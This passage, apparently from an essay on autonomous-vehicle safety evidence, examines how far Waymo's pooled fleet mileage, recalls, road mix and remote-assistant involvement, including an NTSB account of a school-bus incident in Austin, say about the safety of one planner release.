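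The later incidents may have other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Testing only the corrected software would not have revealed that error, so validation has to cover the remote staff too.

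### How much a fleet's record says about one planner

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because smaller samples would make the comparison less certain. About a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, when the fleet covered roughly 15 million miles a month. The faulty school-bus release was in general use for about two months. At the 2026 pace, a release would cover about 30 million miles in two months and, at Waymo's average rates, have about 20 injury crashes and probably no serious crash. If a new release doubled both rates, the roughly 40 injury crashes would be a clear warning, but the chance of seeing no serious crash would still be about even.

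Updates can also follow each other quickly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice in November, once because cars entered closed freeway lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The 271 million miles are therefore evidence more about how the company develops and operates its cars than about the software now running.

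The choice of roads limits the evidence further. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's public comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small, and none of its cities gets much snow. A merge at 25 m/s in front of a driver doing 28 m/s is a motorway manoeuvre, so even the 96% reduction at junctions is little evidence of how safely Waymo's cars would perform it.

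Remote assistants also affect the record. When an assistant identifies what a car's sensors have detected, the planner is only partly responsible for the result, good or bad. Crash totals do not show how often this happens.

Crash reports also omit merges that went well, so they cannot show whether the planner's 20% estimate is right. The daily refusal counts suggested for the safety case could test that estimate within days of a new release.
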